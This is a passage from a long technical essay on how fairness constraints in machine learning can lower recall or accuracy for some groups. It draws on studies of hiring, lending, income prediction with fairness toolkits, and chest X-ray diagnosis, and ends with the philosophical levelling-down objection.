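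The first example shows the problem with invented hiring data on 2,000 people. Past employers hired on work experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women tended to have longer hair. Without a constraint, the model was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. The constrained model raised that figure to 105% by favouring long hair, and its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job. Accuracy fell much further than in the example of 400 applicants because the model changed clear-cut decisions as well as borderline ones.

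Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They then compared a model trained on those records with a constrained version. The constraint moved 43 students from admission to rejection, including five women, all with features more typical of male applicants. Most of the students whose outcome changed had been close to the cut-off.

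The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, which limited the constraint's effect. The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest this method could reach. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point.

Lipton and colleagues also ran the method on public datasets, including one of 30,000 credit card customers. Here "positive" means that the model predicts a default, so being flagged is a burden. The constrained model flagged 21% of women and 25% of men, up from 10% and 12%. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and the ratio between the two rates got slightly worse. The accuracy, base rate and selection rate imply that the model wrongly flagged about 17% of the customers who would not default, up from about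 4%. Lipton and colleagues attribute the poor result to the method's approximate optimisation, which does not guarantee accuracy. Their own thresholds equalised the rates at the same 74% accuracy.

Another dataset, used to predict which customers would leave a company, shows the more familiar pattern. With the constraint applied to married and unmarried customers, the model flagged 19% of unmarried customers, down from 30%, and 16% of married ones, up from 15%. Accuracy fell only from 80% to 79%. Lipton and colleagues do not report recall, but the same arithmetic gives about 55% before the constraint and 44% after, give or take two points for rounding.

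### Loans that hurt the borrower

Approving more people in a group can also hurt some of them, because a default damages the borrower's credit record. To estimate the size of that harm, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, simulated 100,000 applicants from US credit score data collected in 2003. Of the applicants, 12% were Black, and about a third of the Black applicants would repay. Approved borrowers gained 75 points on their credit score if they repaid and lost 150 if they defaulted. Refused applicants' scores did not change.

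With those numbers, a loan raises the expected score only for someone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. A model built for accuracy approves anyone with at least a one-half chance, so it already approves some people whose expected score falls if they take the loan. Lowering the threshold for a group adds more of them.

Jorgensen and colleagues trained a decision tree with and without fairness constraints. Requiring equal selection rates cut the approval gap from 49.4 points to 0.5 and accuracy from 88.2% to 84.7%. Black applicants' credit scores fell on average under this constraint, which was the worst for them of the five tested. Equal recall, equalised odds and equal false-positive rates also left them worse off than the unconstrained model did. The fifth constraint, which equalises only each group's overall share of wrong decisions, left them about as well off as the unconstrained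 model. White applicants' results barely changed, which fits the previous section's rule that the smaller group's threshold moves furthest. In further simulations that made Black applicants the majority, the constrained models' results were close to the unconstrained model's.

The result depends on how many points a default takes off a borrower's score. When a default removed as many points as a repayment added, only equal selection rates lowered Black applicants' average score. Equal selection rates still did worst when a repayment added twice as many points as a default removed.

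Unlike a real American lender's models, the models in the study took race as an input, so the harm did not come from masked candidates. Jorgensen and colleagues also report the gap in recall between the groups, but not the recall of either group. Their evidence concerns the risk of approving people who would default, whereas in the 400-person example the constraint refused people who would have repaid. A lender that corrects low recall by approving more people should first estimate how many of the added borrowers would default and how much that would harm them.

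### A lender's 20,000 applications

European lenders face a similar restriction. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025), a study of peer-to-peer lending in Lithuania, notes that EU law requires gender-neutral credit scoring even if gender helps predict default. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested fairness methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within 12 months. The lender did not record ethnicity, so Alcarva used surnames and postcodes to estimate which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group.

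The main measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734, and its approval rate for the disadvantaged group was 67% of the rate for everyone else. Giving some training examples more weight raised that ratio to 85% and lowered the AUC to 0.723. A neural network without a constraint had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a ratio of only 58%. For a third kind of model, Alcarva trained a separate model to predict each applicant's group from the main model's internal workings, and penalised the main model whenever the prediction was correct. That gave a ratio of 84% and an AUC of 0.765. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

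These scores don't show whether recall held up, because AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants, regardless of how many the lender approves. Alcarva's account of the results gives the gap in recall between the groups, which was 16.5 points for the logistic regression and roughly half that after reweighting, but not either group's recall. The gap could have narrowed because the lender approved more creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group, or because it refused more of them in the other. Each point of recall is about 170 of the roughly 17,000 borrowers who repaid.

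The published figures also conflict. If the approval rates differ by 5.7 points and one is 67% of the other, they must be about 12% and 17%. But 85% of the applicants repaid, so a lender that approved so few could classify at most about a third of them correctly, and Alcarva reports 78.5% accuracy. At least one of these figures must use a different definition from the stated one. Alcarva also writes that no model used the group as an input, yet lists a coefficient for it in the logistic regression. The study is therefore weak evidence that a group-blind lender can close the gap with little loss of accuracy, and it provides no evidence about what happens to recall.

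### The case for treating the same features the same way

Some people would accept lower recall in exchange for a group-blind rule, which gives two applicants with the same income, debts and history the same answer, whatever their race or sex. With group-specific thresholds, the lender in the example would refuse 60 borderline applicants in A while approving all 20 in B with identical features. The refused applicants could fairly complain that they would have got the loan if they had belonged to B. Lipton and colleagues accept that treating groups differently may itself be discrimination in some settings, and give the example of Asian applicants to American universities. They also note that training with group data and deploying without it fits the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which left employers room to design a test in advance so that it is fair to every group.

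This is a good argument for a group-blind model, but a weaker one for adding a fairness constraint to it. The constrained lender refuses borderline applicants because most people with their features belong to A, even though their chance of repaying hasn't changed. The decision therefore still depends on group membership, through features that stand in for it. Lipton and colleagues argue that if those features reveal group membership completely, the model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses it directly. They add that such constraints give developers an incentive to include features that predict a person's group and have little to do with the outcome.

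Group-specific thresholds can also be set so that no one in the disadvantaged group loses an approval they would otherwise have had. A group-blind rule cannot guarantee this, because the lender does not know which of the people it refuses are masked. Someone who cares most about equal treatment has reason to prefer the original model, with its 35-point gap, to the constrained one, while someone who cares most about closing the gap has reason to prefer separate thresholds. Both would benefit if the lender had a feature that separated the 52 people with the borderline profile who would repay from the 48 who would not, because it could then approve more creditworthy applicants in both groups.

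## Income prediction with standard fairness toolkits

Researchers who test fairness methods can usually use race and sex, which American lenders must keep out of their decisions, and many start with the Adult dataset. It holds about 49,000 records from US census data collected in 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. "Positive" means a high income, which the literature treats as the favourable outcome, although the predictions don't affect anyone in the data. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women had a high income. Because women are also a third of the records, they make up about 15% of the high earners.

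A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be 76% accurate overall and 89% accurate for women. An ordinary neural network in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) is 85.6% accurate. High-earning women are 3.6% of the records, so misclassifying all of them instead of none lowers accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points if the other predictions stay the same.

Fairlearn, started by Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM, are free software packages that let a developer add a fairness constraint to such a model with a few lines of code. Both predate 2021, and researchers still rely on them. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses AI Fairness 360 to compare fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data, and Adult is one of its four datasets.

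### The quick-start experiment

In 2023 Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell tested how these packages affect each group. They took Fairlearn's quick-start example, which trains a decision tree on Adult, raised the tree's depth from 4 to 10, and trained it under three fairness constraints. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, so a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 end points and a tree of depth 10 has up to 1,024. The deeper tree can make finer distinctions, but it can also learn chance patterns in the training data.

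Their second example used AI Fairness 360 to reweight the training data. Mittelstadt and colleagues offered both examples as levelling down in practice.

The reweighting example is the weaker evidence because the paper's text identifies the dataset as German Credit, while the figure caption identifies it as Adult. The discrepancy matters because German Credit has only 1,000 records, all from 1973 to 1975, and its coding errors make it impossible to recover a person's sex. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) excluded the dataset from its tests for those reasons.

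### Why the software lowers somebody's rate

The constraint requires equal rates across groups but does not set the rate. Maximising accuracy determines it, and the result is not always low. Suppose a perfect model flags every high earner and nobody else, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women, and the developer then requires equal rates. Flagging 10.9% of both groups would miss 19.5 high earners in every 100 men. Flagging 30.4% of both would wrongly flag 19.5 in every 100 women. There are twice as many men as women, so the second option causes half as many errors. Maximising accuracy would therefore raise the rate for women to 30.4%, keeping recall at 100% and lowering accuracy by 6.5 points.

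Real models level down because their scores are uncertain, and reclassifying people just above the threshold as low earners barely lowers accuracy. Most high earners in the Adult dataset are men, so a model probably places many men just above the threshold. Most women score well below it, so the model sooner runs out of women it can add with little loss of accuracy. The software therefore equalises outcomes partly by dropping men just above the threshold, roughly half of whom are high earners.

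Fairlearn's main training method, the exponentiated gradient reduction, first trains an ordinary model and measures the gap between the groups' flagging rates. It then adds a penalty for flagging people in the group with the higher rate and a reward for flagging people in the other group, and retrains. It repeats this many times, adjusting the penalty and reward, and returns a random mixture of the models it has trained. The final penalty and reward play the same role as λ in the threshold rule, and the method never checks how many high earners it still finds.

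Reweighting works earlier, on the training data. The standard scheme gives each combination of sex and income a weight equal to the share it would have if sex and income were unrelated, divided by the share it does have. With Adult's base rates, the weights are:

| | Share of records | Share if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 20.3% | 16.0% | 0.79 |
| Men, low income | 46.5% | 50.8% | 1.09 |
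| Women, high income | 3.6% | 7.9% | 2.20 |
| Women, low income | 29.6% | 25.3% | 0.85 |

In the weighted data, both sexes have a base rate of 24%. A model that uses sex as a feature and fits these data well will flag a woman when 2.20 × p exceeds 0.85 × (1 − p), where p is her true chance of a high income. Her threshold is therefore 0.28, and the same calculation gives 0.58 for a man. Reweighting thus shifts both thresholds without setting them explicitly, which raises recall for women and lowers it for men.

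Requiring equal error rates adds another source of loss. For each group, a set of scores allows only certain pairs of recall and false-positive rate, and every group must have the same pair. If the scores separate high and low earners better among women than among men, the model may have to make some women's decisions at random to raise their error rates to the men's. Cruz and Hardt note that strict equality can in this way keep all groups but one below their best accuracy. In their illustration, allowing error rates to differ by five percentage points removed the need for random decisions.

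Despite Yang and colleagues' theorem, both groups' rates can fall even in a group-aware model if training goes wrong. This can easily happen with a tree that has a thousand leaves, because the tree can satisfy the constraint on its training data but violate it on new data.

### What a gap leaves out

Most papers on fairness methods report accuracy and the gap between groups. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026), for example, tests its method on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, and reports accuracy, the gap in recall and the gap in selection rates. These measures show how far apart the groups are, but not whether a gap narrowed because the worse-off group's rate rose or because the better-off group's rate fell.

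*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports more gaps between groups than most papers do, but the problem remains. Its main test uses ACSIncome, a newer and larger census dataset that has begun to replace Adult. The method cut the recall gap between two groups from 14 points to 10 while accuracy stayed at 79%. The precision gap widened from five points to seven, which suggests that the adjustment had a drawback that accuracy did not reflect.

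*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compared five training penalties on Adult, with sex as the group. Without a penalty, the network's selection rates for men and women differed by 16.5 points. The penalties cut that gap to between 0.7 and 2.7 points, with accuracy of 81.8% to 83.3%. Four of them widened the gap in error rates from 8.4 points to between 12 and 20, and only the paper's own method reduced both gaps.

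Accuracy and the gaps don't determine how many high earners these models stopped finding. The model trained with the penalty that left accuracy at 82.4% made 3.2 more mistakes per 100 people than the original network, and about 24 in every 100 people are high earners. If all the extra mistakes were missed high earners, recall fell by 13 points. If the model also raised fewer false alarms, recall fell further. If the extra mistakes were all false alarms, recall didn't fall at all. Reporting recall for men and women would show which happened.

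The gap in selection rates is also measured at a single threshold. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) tested three methods from AI Fairness 360 while varying the share of people flagged. The gap varied widely with that share, so developers who check it at the default threshold cannot rely on the result if they then flag more or fewer people.

### Rates for each group, before and after

The fullest evidence on who gains and who loses comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They applied eight fairness methods to five datasets, including Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with four kinds of model. They ran each combination 20 times and recorded selection rate, recall and false-positive rate for each group. "Positive" always means the favourable outcome, so recall on COMPAS is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model correctly predicted would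 not.

The table gives averages over 32 tasks for four of the methods. The last column is the largest fall in the privileged group's recall in any single task.

| | Recall, privileged group | Recall, unprivileged group | Selection rates (privileged, unprivileged) | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 70.4% | 60.5% | 48.9%, 34.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 64.9% | 46.2%, 35.4% | 17.5 points |
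| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% | 44.6%, 38.5% | 18.9 points |
| Equal error rates, set after training | 66.0% | 63.1% | 46.5%, 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| FairSMOTE (rebalanced data) | 66.9% | 68.7% | 46.2%, 39.7% | 35.7 points |

On average, the privileged group lost recall and the unprivileged group gained it, which is the usual outcome for tables of this kind. Across all eight methods, the privileged group's recall fell significantly in 130 of 256 comparisons and rose in 19, while the unprivileged group's rose in 142 and fell in 11. Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with levelling down, which they define as every group losing or nobody gaining. Mittelstadt and colleagues define levelling down more broadly, to include pulling the better-off group down. In that sense most of these methods still level down, though they also level up, so the result corrects the 2023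 picture without overturning it.

Overall recall can fall even when one group gains about as much recall as the other loses. In Chen and colleagues' averages across five datasets, reweighting lowered the privileged group's recall by 5.8 points and raised the other group's by 5.6. It also lowered the privileged group's false-positive rate by 4.3 points and raised the other's by 3.8. If these changes occurred in Adult, with men as the privileged group, overall recall would fall by about four points, because men are 85% of the high earners. Overall accuracy would fall by a tenth of a point, because the false positives avoided among men would almost offset the additional high earners missed among men and the new false positives among women. This is an illustration, since the averages are not specific to Adult, but none of the changes is unusual.

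Some results are also much worse than the averages. In one task, FairSMOTE, which creates artificial training examples until the groups are balanced, cut the privileged group's recall from 53.9% to 18.2%. Its average loss across all tasks was only 3.5 points.

Chen and colleagues report precision only for all groups combined, so their data do not show how much it fell among the people whom the methods newly favoured. The higher false-positive rates in the unprivileged group suggest that precision often fell among these people.

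### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for each group's recall, selection rate or precision, or a ceiling for a harm such as the false-positive rate. A group that already meets the limit doesn't have to change, so making it worse off doesn't help satisfy the constraint. The developer has to decide what limit is acceptable.

The two groups of 1,000 patients from the second section, with 100 cases in A and 40 in B, show how such a rule can reduce recall.

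| Rule | Flagged in A (with the disease) | Flagged in B (with the disease) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 (70) | 30 (20) | 95.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Equal recall, met at 50% | 60 (50) | 30 (20) | 95.5% | 50.0% | 77.8% |
| Recall at least 70% | 100 (70) | 46 (28) | 95.5% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| Recall at least 80% | 400 (80) | 54 (32) | 81.5% | 80.0% | 24.7% |

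A minimum recall of 70% gives both groups the same recall, as an equality rule could, but it rules out equalising recall by missing 20 more patients in A. It lowers precision by two points and leaves accuracy unchanged.

A minimum of 80% is harder to meet. Only 30 cases remain among the 900 people in A whom the model did not flag. If those cases are spread evenly, the service must flag 300 more people to find ten of them. A better ranking would need fewer, but the number of extra people flagged rises steeply once the minimum goes beyond what the scores can separate. The clinic would then do better to look for a better test than to insist on 80%.

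Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a group meets a minimum rate. With 40 cases in group B, a true recall of 70% has a standard error of about seven points, so a sample could easily show 60% or 80%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure that B meets the minimum must aim well above it or collect more cases. Equality rules have the same problem, but it gets less attention because they don't set a level that each group must reach.

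Others object that a minimum allows inequality. If both groups must reach 70% and one reaches 95%, the other can stay at 70%. Someone who thinks the gap is wrong in itself will not accept that, and a developer can respond only by raising the minimum towards the better group's level, which has the drawbacks shown in the table.

Chen and colleagues tried something close to this rule on real data. They applied MirrorFair, the best of their eight methods, only to the unprivileged group and left the privileged group's predictions unchanged. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, accuracy was no different in 28 of 32 tasks, better in two and worse in two. The privileged group's recall was higher in 16 tasks, and the unprivileged group's recall was the same in 31. Overall precision was lower in six tasks and higher in none. The selection rate rose 3.3 points above the original models' rate,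 compared with 2.3 points when MirrorFair was applied to everyone, so the change needs slightly more places.

Yet it scored worse on the usual fairness measures. The gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one. The privileged group kept its recall and the unprivileged group made the same gains as before, but the gap measures only the difference between the groups.

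Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the privileged group's threshold fixed and lowering the other group's until the selection rates matched. This gave lower accuracy than MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks. Accuracy similarly fell in the worked example when the service raised B's selection rate to A's.

### Claims that fairness is free

Many researchers claim that their fairness methods beat earlier ones, or close a gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. Cruz and Hardt tested such claims in 2023 by training about 11,000 models. Their five main tasks, which included predicting income, employment and health insurance, used data from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. For each of these tasks they trained 1,000 models, combining four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods and varying the settings at random. They measured accuracy and the largest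 difference between racial groups in recall or false-positive rate.

They then took the most accurate model for each task, regardless of fairness, and gave each group its own threshold. The adjusted model matched or beat all 1,000 others at every level of inequality, within the margin of error. Hardt, Price and Srebro had published this method in 2016, and hundreds of papers had since tried to improve on it.

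Cruz and Hardt attribute the apparent improvements partly to unequal comparisons. Researchers usually required exact equality between groups when they applied the 2016 method but allowed some gap when they applied their own, which made the older method appear to lose more accuracy. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of the 2016 method that accepts any chosen gap.

Researchers also compared methods that started from different models, which can hide the accuracy lost to a fairness constraint. Suppose a new fairness method and an ordinary model are both 82% accurate, but the method has a small gap between groups and the ordinary model has a large one. The constraint may still have lowered the method's accuracy if its scores are better than the ordinary model's. To check, Cruz and Hardt reverse the constraint, a step they call unprocessing: they keep the fair model's scores and choose the thresholds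 that give the highest accuracy with no fairness rule. If that gives 84%, the constraint lowered accuracy by two points, and the better scores made up for the loss.

In three of the five tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the best scores. Some of these methods use far more computing time, about ten times as much for the exponentiated gradient reduction. This may explain part of the gain, so a developer who finds that a constraint raised accuracy should suspect that the original model was poor.

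Cruz and Hardt rank models by accuracy, so the best model at a given gap can still miss many cases. Their formula does let users who care about missed cases weight the two kinds of error separately. Their method works only where the law allows a group-aware model. They tested it only on tabular data, where ordinary models come close to the best possible scores, and leave images and text to others.

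Later work mostly agrees, with one dispute over method. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) argue that adjustment after training is suboptimal when it randomly reverses some decisions. They prove that retraining a neural network's last layer with a separate offset for each group does better. These offsets are close to group thresholds, so the result supports the simple method more than it undermines it.

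Chai and colleagues also estimated the highest accuracy that a given kind of model could reach at each level of fairness, on Adult, COMPAS and a set of face photographs. Accuracy dropped noticeably as the requirement for equal selection rates tightened. It hardly moved under the requirement for equal error rates, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates is not inherent. The estimate is an upper limit. It caps each group's accuracy at what ordinary training achieves but otherwise allows any recall and false-positive rate, including values that no real model could produce. Among women in Adult, for instance, a ten-point fall in recall leaves accuracy unchanged if the false-positive rate falls by 1.2 points. The estimated accuracy can therefore stay flat even when recall falls a lot.

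*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds several kinds of unfairness into one total. On Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a bank marketing dataset, it finds that existing fairness methods move unfairness from one measure to another without improving all of them, but that making the model more accurate reduces the total. Cruz and Hardt similarly advise anyone who has decided to equalise error rates to train the most accurate model available first and set the groups' thresholds afterwards.

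## Chest X-rays and other medical images

Cruz and Hardt tested group thresholds only on tabular data. Hospitals use models on images, and if a model misses a disease, the patient may wait longer for a doctor or go without treatment. Chest X-rays are the best-studied example because three American hospitals, in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda, have released more than 700,000 of them. The releases include patients' age and sex and, in some cases, race and insurance.

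### Which patients the models miss

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues found in *CheXclusion* (2020) that recall differed between groups of patients in all three datasets and for every diagnosis they tested. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues studied which patients neural networks wrongly classify as healthy. They trained the networks to predict the diseases in each image, and a "no finding" label for images that show none of them. Predicting "no finding" for an ill patient is a false positive on that label but a missed case of disease, so their underdiagnosis rate is 100% minus the recall for disease. In this section, a true case is always an ill patient, even where the original paper treats "no finding" as the positive class.

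In the Boston data, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They often missed it even more in patients in two of these groups. In the Bethesda data, the models missed disease most often in men and patients over 80, but the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images.

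Later work finds gaps of similar or greater size. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested models trained on images and text, and found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. A systematic review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), cites racial gaps in recall of more than 28 points in some patient groups. It warns that a model can have such gaps even when its overall AUC, which measures how well it ranks people, is acceptable.

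The groups whose disease the models missed most often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues infer that the models lean towards labelling these patients healthy, since a model that was worse at reading their X-rays would make more errors of both kinds. The two groups of 1,000 patients in the second section show that a lower base rate can produce the same pattern without any fault in the scores. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues still consider the gap in recall unfair, because the patients the models miss are at a disadvantage whatever the reason.

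Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how general this is, using 133 models and about 700,000 images. Only two of the hospitals recorded race. Within each, none of the 117 chest X-ray models had an AUC that differed significantly between racial groups. False-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of six. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest recall.

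If the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, a hospital can lower the threshold for the group whose cases the model misses more often. This finds more of that group's cases but raises more false alarms, and it doesn't require retraining the model or change anyone else's result. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test such a remedy, but Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied thresholds for rare diseases in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*. Changing how the model's scores became decisions cut the share of rare findings missed from 86.6% to 74.1%, which nearly doubled recall. It also lowered the miss rate of the worst-off group when patients were grouped by sex, age, race or insurance.

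### Equalising error rates on chest X-rays

Many fairness methods change the model but not the threshold. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine of these methods with ordinary training on the Boston and Stanford X-rays. They trained separate models to predict "no finding", a collapsed lung and a fracture, and measured the results by race, sex and age.

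Two of the nine methods were simple. One showed the model equal numbers of images from each group, and the other trained a separate model for each group. Four tried to equalise error rates, for instance by penalising a model whose average score for ill patients differed between groups. The other three tried to improve results for the worst-off group or the worst-predicted patients, usually by giving them more weight in training. None of the more elaborate methods did better than showing equal numbers of images on any measure for the worst-off group.

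As Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty in three of the equalising methods, the gaps between ethnic groups in recall and false-positive rate fell to zero. But AUC dropped sharply, the scores became badly calibrated, and no group improved on any measure overall. Models that correctly identified more healthy patients missed correspondingly more ill ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods reached equality by worsening performance for all groups.

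A lower AUC usually means lower recall at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of the same width, and the hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. A model with an AUC of 0.85 then finds 57% of the ill patients, and one with an AUC of 0.80 finds 46%. If 5% of patients are ill, this 11-point fall in recall lowers accuracy by only about half a point.

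Zhang and colleagues chose the final version of each method by the AUC of its worst-off group. This led them to choose weak penalties, which left most of the gaps in place. A developer who wants to serve the worst-off group as well as possible would therefore barely use these penalties.

Another problem is that software assigned the labels from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding", only 64.1% of the labels were right. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Part of the measured gap between old and young patients may come from wrong labels, and lowering recall for the young would not correct those labels. Older patients also tend to have several conditions at once, which makes their X-rays harder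 to read. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues advise against trying to close every gap.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

A fairness constraint on an image model can also lower performance without helping any group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested published methods on models that recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Many of the methods narrowed the gap in recall between men and women. However, all but one lowered recall itself, and every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who share an author with this study, summarise the result as most methods reducing average recall in every group.

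A large neural network can memorise its training images almost perfectly, even if their labels are shuffled at random. Its recall on those images is then close to 100% in every group, and its false-positive rate is close to zero. If the developer measures the gap between groups on the training images, a penalty on that gap has almost nothing to correct. The model may still miss disease in far more women than men when it is used on new images.

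Zietlow and colleagues put this as a sum. A group's error on new images is the noise in its labels, plus the errors that the model makes because it cannot fit the pattern (bias), plus the errors that arise because it saw one particular set of training examples and not another (variance). The first two nearly vanish for a large image model, so

gap between groups ≈ difference between the groups' variances

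That difference appears only in held-out data, the images that the developer keeps out of training. Simple models of tabular data, by contrast, make many errors even on their training data, so a fairness constraint applied to that data usually carries over to new people.

The gaps may have shrunk because the models got worse. A model that guesses at random has the same recall for everyone, so making a model worse tends to bring its groups closer together. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties merely add noise to the training, and that some methods add unsuitable artificial images. The test on faces is not direct evidence about X-rays, but Zhang and colleagues' results fit the explanation.

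Zietlow and colleagues also tried to help the worst-off group directly. During training, their method finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out images, then creates more training images for that group by blending similar faces. The table shows averages over 32 attributes, using the version of each model with the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Groups and training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Recall gap |
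|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 images | Ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| | Extra images for the worst group | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Sex and true answer, 160,000 images | Ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| | Extra images for the worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, accuracy rose slightly both overall and for the worst group, but the recall gap widened. In the main comparison with other methods, the new method also raised accuracy and lowered recall. Protecting a group's accuracy does not protect its recall, for the same reason that high overall accuracy does not guarantee high recall.

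The lower half of the table shows a way round this, using four groups that combine sex with the true answer, such as men wearing glasses. Accuracy within that group is the recall for men. The method raised the lowest of these rates by more than six points and nearly halved the recall gap, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. A developer of a medical model could treat the ill patients of each sex or race as separate groups. This would still require enough ill patients in each group to measure recall, and it would cause some false alarms.

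### Whether fairness survives at a new hospital

A model that treats groups equally where it was built may not do so elsewhere. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays and tested them on images from five other collections. The models covered four diagnostic labels, six training methods, and groups defined by age, sex, race, and sex and race together.

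In the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. Two methods closed that gap while AUC stayed about the same. One gives more weight to the group with the largest errors, and the other trains the model against a second network that predicts the patient's group. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2024 study, had reported a worse result two years earlier. They had increased the penalty until the gap vanished, whereas the 2024 researchers searched a large number of models for the best compromise.

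The fairer models also got worse in some ways that AUC did not show. For "no finding" and for fluid around the lungs, they had lower average precision and lower F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall, so at least one of them must have fallen. The fairer "no finding" models were also less evenly calibrated across groups, so the same score meant a different risk in different patients. A doctor following a guideline that bases treatment on risk would then treat equally ill patients differently.

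Models with high AUC in Boston still tended to have high AUC at the other hospitals, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient grouping. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between the gaps was positive but weak. One model trained on the Stanford X-rays missed disease equally often in men and women there. On the Boston X-rays, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so it missed disease in women about three points more often.

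Choosing the models whose internal workings contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average over 42 tests, than choosing the models with the smallest gap at the original hospital. A constraint that lowers recall at the first hospital may therefore not make outcomes more equal at the second. The hospital that installs a model needs to measure each group's recall on its own patients. The US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test their models at an outside hospital.

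### Lowering recall for white patients

Mittelstadt and colleagues use an imaginary lung-cancer model to ask whether any of this can be justified. The model predicts who will develop the disease, and its recall is lower for Black patients than for white patients. Suppose, to put numbers on the example, that it finds 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The developer flags more of the Black patients about whom the model is least certain, which raises recall for Black patients to 70%. The developer accepts the extra false alarms because an unnecessary scan does far less harm than an untreated cancer.

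Raising recall for Black patients further would cause more false alarms than the developer will accept, but a gap of ten points remains. The developer can still close it by flagging fewer white patients until their recall also falls to 70%. The model then misses ten more of every 100 future cancers among white patients, while results for Black patients stay the same.

Software that maximises accuracy under an equal-recall rule changes recall for both groups, and the more it lowers white patients' recall, the less it has to raise Black patients' recall. Black patients could therefore end up worse off than if the developer had closed the gap only by flagging more of them. Setting a minimum recall for every group, as in the previous section, avoids this.

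Lowering recall spares some white patients a scan, since the model stops flagging some who would never have developed cancer. Overtreatment is a real harm in some screening programmes, such as mammography. But if the original threshold already balanced missed cancers against false alarms correctly, raising it makes white patients worse off as a group. If it was too low, the developer has a good reason to raise it regardless of equality.

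### When equality might justify the loss

Philosophers have long argued about cases like this. The levelling-down objection is that strict egalitarians, who judge a distribution only by how equal it is, would have to prefer everyone being equally badly off to some people doing better and nobody doing worse. The philosophers Christiano and Braynen, cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, give the example of a lifeboat with three passengers that will sink unless one goes overboard. A strict egalitarian would have to prefer letting all three drown. The objection rests on the idea that an outcome can only be better if it is better for somebody.

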